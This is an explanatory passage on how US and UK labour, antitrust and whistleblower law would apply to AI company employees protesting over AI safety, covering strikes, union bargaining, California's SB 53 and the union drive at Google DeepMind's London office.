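1. She acted with colleagues, on their behalf, or to get them to join her. A purely personal complaint doesn't count.
2. She was trying to improve their situation as employees, such as their pay, hours, safety at work or job security.
3. She didn't use a method that forfeits protection, such as violence, sabotage or revealing genuine trade secrets.

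Most AI safety protests have trouble meeting the second condition. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, ruled against two nursing-home employees who had called a state hotline about dangerous heat in the building. The Board decided they were concerned about the residents rather than their own working conditions. An engineer who warns that a model could help someone build a biological weapon is in a similar position, because the danger to her is no greater than the danger to anyone else.

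Attacking the product is also risky. In 1953 the Supreme Court let a television station dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets calling its programmes second-rate. The technicians were in a contract dispute with the station, but the leaflets didn't mention it. AI staff who publicly call a model unsafe, without linking the criticism to their own working conditions, could also lose protection.

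Legal protection can depend on which objection employees raise, even when the facts are the same. Suppose managers cut a safety test from two months to one week. The law probably protects testers who object together that they would have to work every night to finish, but probably not testers who object only that the public could get hurt. Testers who care about both have reason to include both in their letter to managers.

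Korbak's conversations with METR and Balesni's work on monitoring were about AI models, so this law would probably not have protected them. It would better protect colleagues who walked out to get the three reinstated, because a dispute over dismissals is about working conditions. Staff could also demand written rules on when they may talk to outside evaluators, since those rules determine what they can be fired for.

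Even employees with a strong case may gain little. They have six months to file a charge with the Board, which can order the company to rehire them with back pay but can't fine it. The company can avoid such an order by proving it would have dismissed them anyway for another reason, such as a breach of its information rules. A disputed case can take years, and the company will have released several new models by then.

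### What a union could bargain over

If most of a group of employees vote for a union, the company has to bargain with it in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which are called mandatory subjects. The company doesn't have to agree to anything, but the union can strike over these subjects.

Business strategy is usually a permissive subject of bargaining, which both sides may discuss but neither has to. In 1981 the Supreme Court gave advertising, financing, and the type and design of products as examples of decisions that affect jobs only indirectly. The size and release date of the next model seem to belong with these. A union could ask OpenAI to delay a model by three months, and OpenAI could lawfully decline to discuss it.

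The company would still have to bargain over how such decisions affect staff. If Anthropic paused training for a year, for example, a union could demand talks about transfers, severance and what happened to employees' shares. Bargaining of this kind would be more useful to capabilities staff seeking compensation for a pause than to safety staff trying to bring one about.

The law also excludes supervisors, who use their own judgment to hire, fire, discipline, assign or direct other employees, or to effectively recommend such decisions. They can't insist on being part of a union's bargaining group, and a company can generally fire them for joining a protest. A related rule excludes managers who help set company policy. A head of pretraining or a chief scientist such as Jeff Dean would almost certainly be unprotected, although these are the people a company would find hardest to replace.

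Many people with senior titles are probably still covered. A researcher who suggests experiments to three colleagues isn't a supervisor if someone else assigns the colleagues' work and reviews their performance. Directing 40 AI agents doesn't make someone a supervisor either, because the definition refers to authority over employees. As agents take over more of the work, fewer researchers may have human subordinates, so more of them could qualify for protection just as they become easier to replace.

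### Strikes and permanent replacements

Employees can strike with or without a union, but in *Mackay Radio* (1938), the Supreme Court said that an employer may hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or other economic demands. The employer can't fire the strikers for striking, but it doesn't have to dismiss their replacements when the strike ends. Replaced strikers who offer to return go on a list and have a right to the next suitable openings.

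The rule is different if employees strike over an unfair labour practice, meaning a violation of the labour law. They can have their jobs back when they offer to return, even if the company has to dismiss their replacements. Suppose 40 members of a training team walk out for higher pay, and the company hires 25 replacements. When the strike ends, 15 strikers go back and the other 25 wait for openings. If the 40 had walked out because the company illegally fired a colleague for organising, all 40 could return.

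An economic strike can become an unfair labor practice strike if the company breaks labor law while the strike is going on. Strikers who rely on this take a risk, because they often won't know whether the National Labor Relations Board agrees that the strike changed until long after the company has replaced them.

The threat of replacement is weaker for scarce researchers, since a company can't easily hire 25 people who have run large training runs. Visa rules also make it harder to replace strikers with new recruits from abroad, because an employer applying to hire someone on an H-1B visa has to declare that there is no strike in that occupation at that workplace. Striking doesn't by itself end a current H-1B holder's right to stay, although losing the job would.

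Two kinds of protest discussed earlier have much less protection. Employees who take full pay but refuse part of their work are usually on what lawyers call a partial strike, and the company can discipline or dismiss them. In the United States, this would apply to "research strikes" and to engineers who come to work but refuse capabilities tasks. A walkout whose only demand is that the company stop training a model may also be unprotected, because the demand isn't about working conditions.

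### Reasons for more optimism

The resignation agreement described earlier was proposed partly because these rules made an ordinary union look unrealistic. Matt Bruenig, a labour lawyer who used to work for the National Labor Relations Board, replied in October 2026 with a detailed thread. The proposal's author added a note to the post saying that Bruenig largely disagreed with its pessimism and had made a union seem possible.

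Employees with enough leverage can win demands that the law doesn't require a company to bargain over, because the company is still free to agree to them. They can also turn some safety demands into employment terms. For example, a right to refuse weapons work without punishment concerns an employee's duties, so a company is much more likely to be legally required to bargain over it than over a ban on weapons work. If everyone on a team used that right, the company would have trouble doing the work.

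Another reader of the post listed ordinary contract terms that would address many of the obstacles facing AI staff, including dismissal only for good cause, help with immigration, guaranteed severance, and shares that keep vesting during a strike. Under a good-cause rule, OpenAI might have had to show an independent arbitrator what Korbak, Wang and Balesni had done wrong. These terms would make it safer for union members to raise concerns about AI risk, and a union could win them without bringing up the subject.

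But union members might not use their protection this way. A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* observes that workers often act to protect their own safety, but much more rarely act over harms, such as pollution, that mostly affect other people. Steinhorn reports that only 3.7% of Americans in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union. She also quotes a DeepMind employee who says some Anthropic staff are becoming more open to unionizing, partly because they worry about who controls the company.

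### Whether staff can coordinate when companies can't

Antitrust law, the basis of the subscribers' lawsuit over an alleged slowdown agreement, gives workers more freedom to act together than it gives companies. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, "the labor of a human being is not a commodity", and since 1941 the Supreme Court has largely exempted unions from antitrust law if they act in their own interest and don't combine with non-labour groups. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore form one union and strike on the same day for the same working conditions.

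A union could lose its exemption from antitrust law by cooperating with employers. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against a New York electricians' union that had joined local manufacturers and contractors to keep out competing equipment. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders privately encouraged a joint union walkout because they both wanted a slower race, the walkout could be illegal for similar reasons, even though an employer's support makes most protests safer for staff.

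Agreements between a union and several employers can also be exempt from antitrust law if they closely concern working conditions. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld a deal in which Chicago butchers got grocers to stop selling fresh meat after 6 p.m. The deal limited competition between shops, but it also set butchers' working hours. AI companies might be able to agree with a union that nobody has to supervise training runs at night or at weekends. A shared limit on the size of models would be much harder to defend, since it has little to do with anyone's working day.

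It is unclear how courts would treat the conditional pledge for staff at seven companies. Its signatories would be employees withholding their own labour, which favours them. But they wouldn't have a union, and they would be trying to slow an industry rather than improve their jobs. A court might decide that the dispute wasn't about labour.

*Unions for AI safety?* also suggests that workers elsewhere in the supply chain, such as those who make chips, could put pressure on AI companies. American law bans most strikes of this kind. When dockworkers refused to load ships bound for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan, the Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that one labour law prevented courts from ordering them back to work, but that another made the boycott illegal. Unions can still ask the public to boycott a company's products.

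### Which disclosures the law protects

Whistleblower laws suit safety concerns better because they protect people who report a danger to others. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most important one for frontier AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, would cover more people and more kinds of danger.

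| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Violations of federal law involving AI, failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger, and security gaps that could let someone steal AI technology |
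| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people in the company who can investigate |
| Whom they can't tell | Journalists, outside researchers, the public | Journalists, outside researchers, the public |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly. A model would have to be capable of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something such as a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. An engineer who learned that a chatbot was encouraging teenagers to harm themselves would need to rely on other laws for protection.

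Most capabilities staff would fall outside SB 53's special whistleblower protections. A pretraining engineer may be the first to notice something alarming about a new model, but these protections cover her only if managing such risks is part of her job. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but mainly when they report that someone has broken the law, and much of what worries AI staff is legal.

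SB 53 protects the people it covers more strongly than labour law does. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company is doing about their report.

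Korbak's work on the Hugging Face investigation was probably the kind of job SB 53 covers. If OpenAI had dismissed him for warning its board or the state attorney general about a catastrophic risk, he might have had a strong case. But METR and Greenblatt aren't on the law's list of people he could tell. An employee who wants protection has to go to the authorities first, even if an outside evaluator would understand the danger better.

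The federal bill would not close that gap, and it does not appear to have become law. But Anthropic's employees gained some federal protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026. Federal law forbids listed companies to punish staff for reporting suspected fraud against shareholders to federal agencies, Congress or their managers. This might protect an employee who believed that Anthropic's prospectus had misled investors about its safety testing and reported it. Google's staff have had the same protection for years.

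British whistleblowing law covers a wider range of workers and topics. DeepMind's London staff can report a danger to the health or safety of any individual, wherever that person is, without showing that 50 people might die. The law protects them most clearly when they tell their employer or an official regulator, and sets stricter conditions for going to a journalist.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

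DeepMind's London staff are closer to having a recognised union than employees at any other frontier AI company. The *Financial Times* reported that about 300 of them were trying to join the Communication Workers Union by April 2025. The campaign grew in 2026 after Google's contract with the Pentagon, and in November, according to WIRED, it reached the Central Arbitration Committee, the British public body that can order an employer to recognise a union.

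The organisers mainly want to influence what their work is used for. They want Google to restore its old weapons pledge and let each employee refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially work on technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or carry out surveillance. Steinhorn writes that anger over the Israeli military's use of Google's technology in Gaza motivated much of the drive, and that some members joined because they feared AI would strengthen authoritarian governments.

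The Google employees behind the campaign run it without public leaders, an idea they took partly from Serbia's student protest movement. This makes it harder for Google to weaken the group by promoting, transferring or dismissing one important person. British law also makes it automatically unfair to dismiss someone for belonging to a union or taking part in its activities at an appropriate time.

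The union would represent 1,200 people and needs more votes for recognition than against. Under the older British rules it would also have needed votes from at least 40% of the whole group, or 480 people, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 removed that requirement. If 601 people voted, 301 votes would be enough, about a quarter of the group. The organisers hope more than half the group will vote, since Google could easily dismiss a union that won by 120 votes to 119.

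DeepMind's managers first argued that unions were undemocratic, according to the employees who spoke to Steinhorn. The company now argues that staff could negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, not over contracts or technologies. This is close to the legal minimum. If the CAC orders recognition, an employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless it agrees to more, so Google could legally refuse to discuss the Pentagon.

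Recognition would still give the union some useful rights. Google would have to share information the union needed for bargaining, consult it before large layoffs, and give its representatives paid time off for their duties. In pay negotiations, the union could also offer to accept a smaller raise in return for something else, such as a right to refuse military work. British collective agreements aren't usually enforceable in court, so staff would want that right in their individual contracts as well, where Google couldn't simply withdraw it.

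The union could also organise a strike, even without recognition from Google. It would have to hold a ballot and tell Google in advance, so a lawful "research strike" couldn't be secret. The dispute would have to be mainly about employment. A demand to be excused from weapons projects probably qualifies, because it concerns the work employees have to do. A judge might decide that a strike to make Google cancel its military contracts is political, and Google could then ask for an order to stop it.

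The campaign may already have had some effect. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who took part in it before resigning over military work, revealed that DeepMind's contracts forbade staff from ever disparaging the company. DeepMind is now looking to change that clause, including for people who have already signed it, but had not announced a final change by the start of December. The change would be a small concession, as it was when OpenAI gave up a similar clause in 2024. Employees told Steinhorn that managers, already worried about losing researchers, had been "timid" in opposing the union since the bad publicity.

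As of 1 December 2026, staff had not yet voted on recognition. Liguori says that DeepMind can't risk a strike, but that its employees aren't close to calling one.
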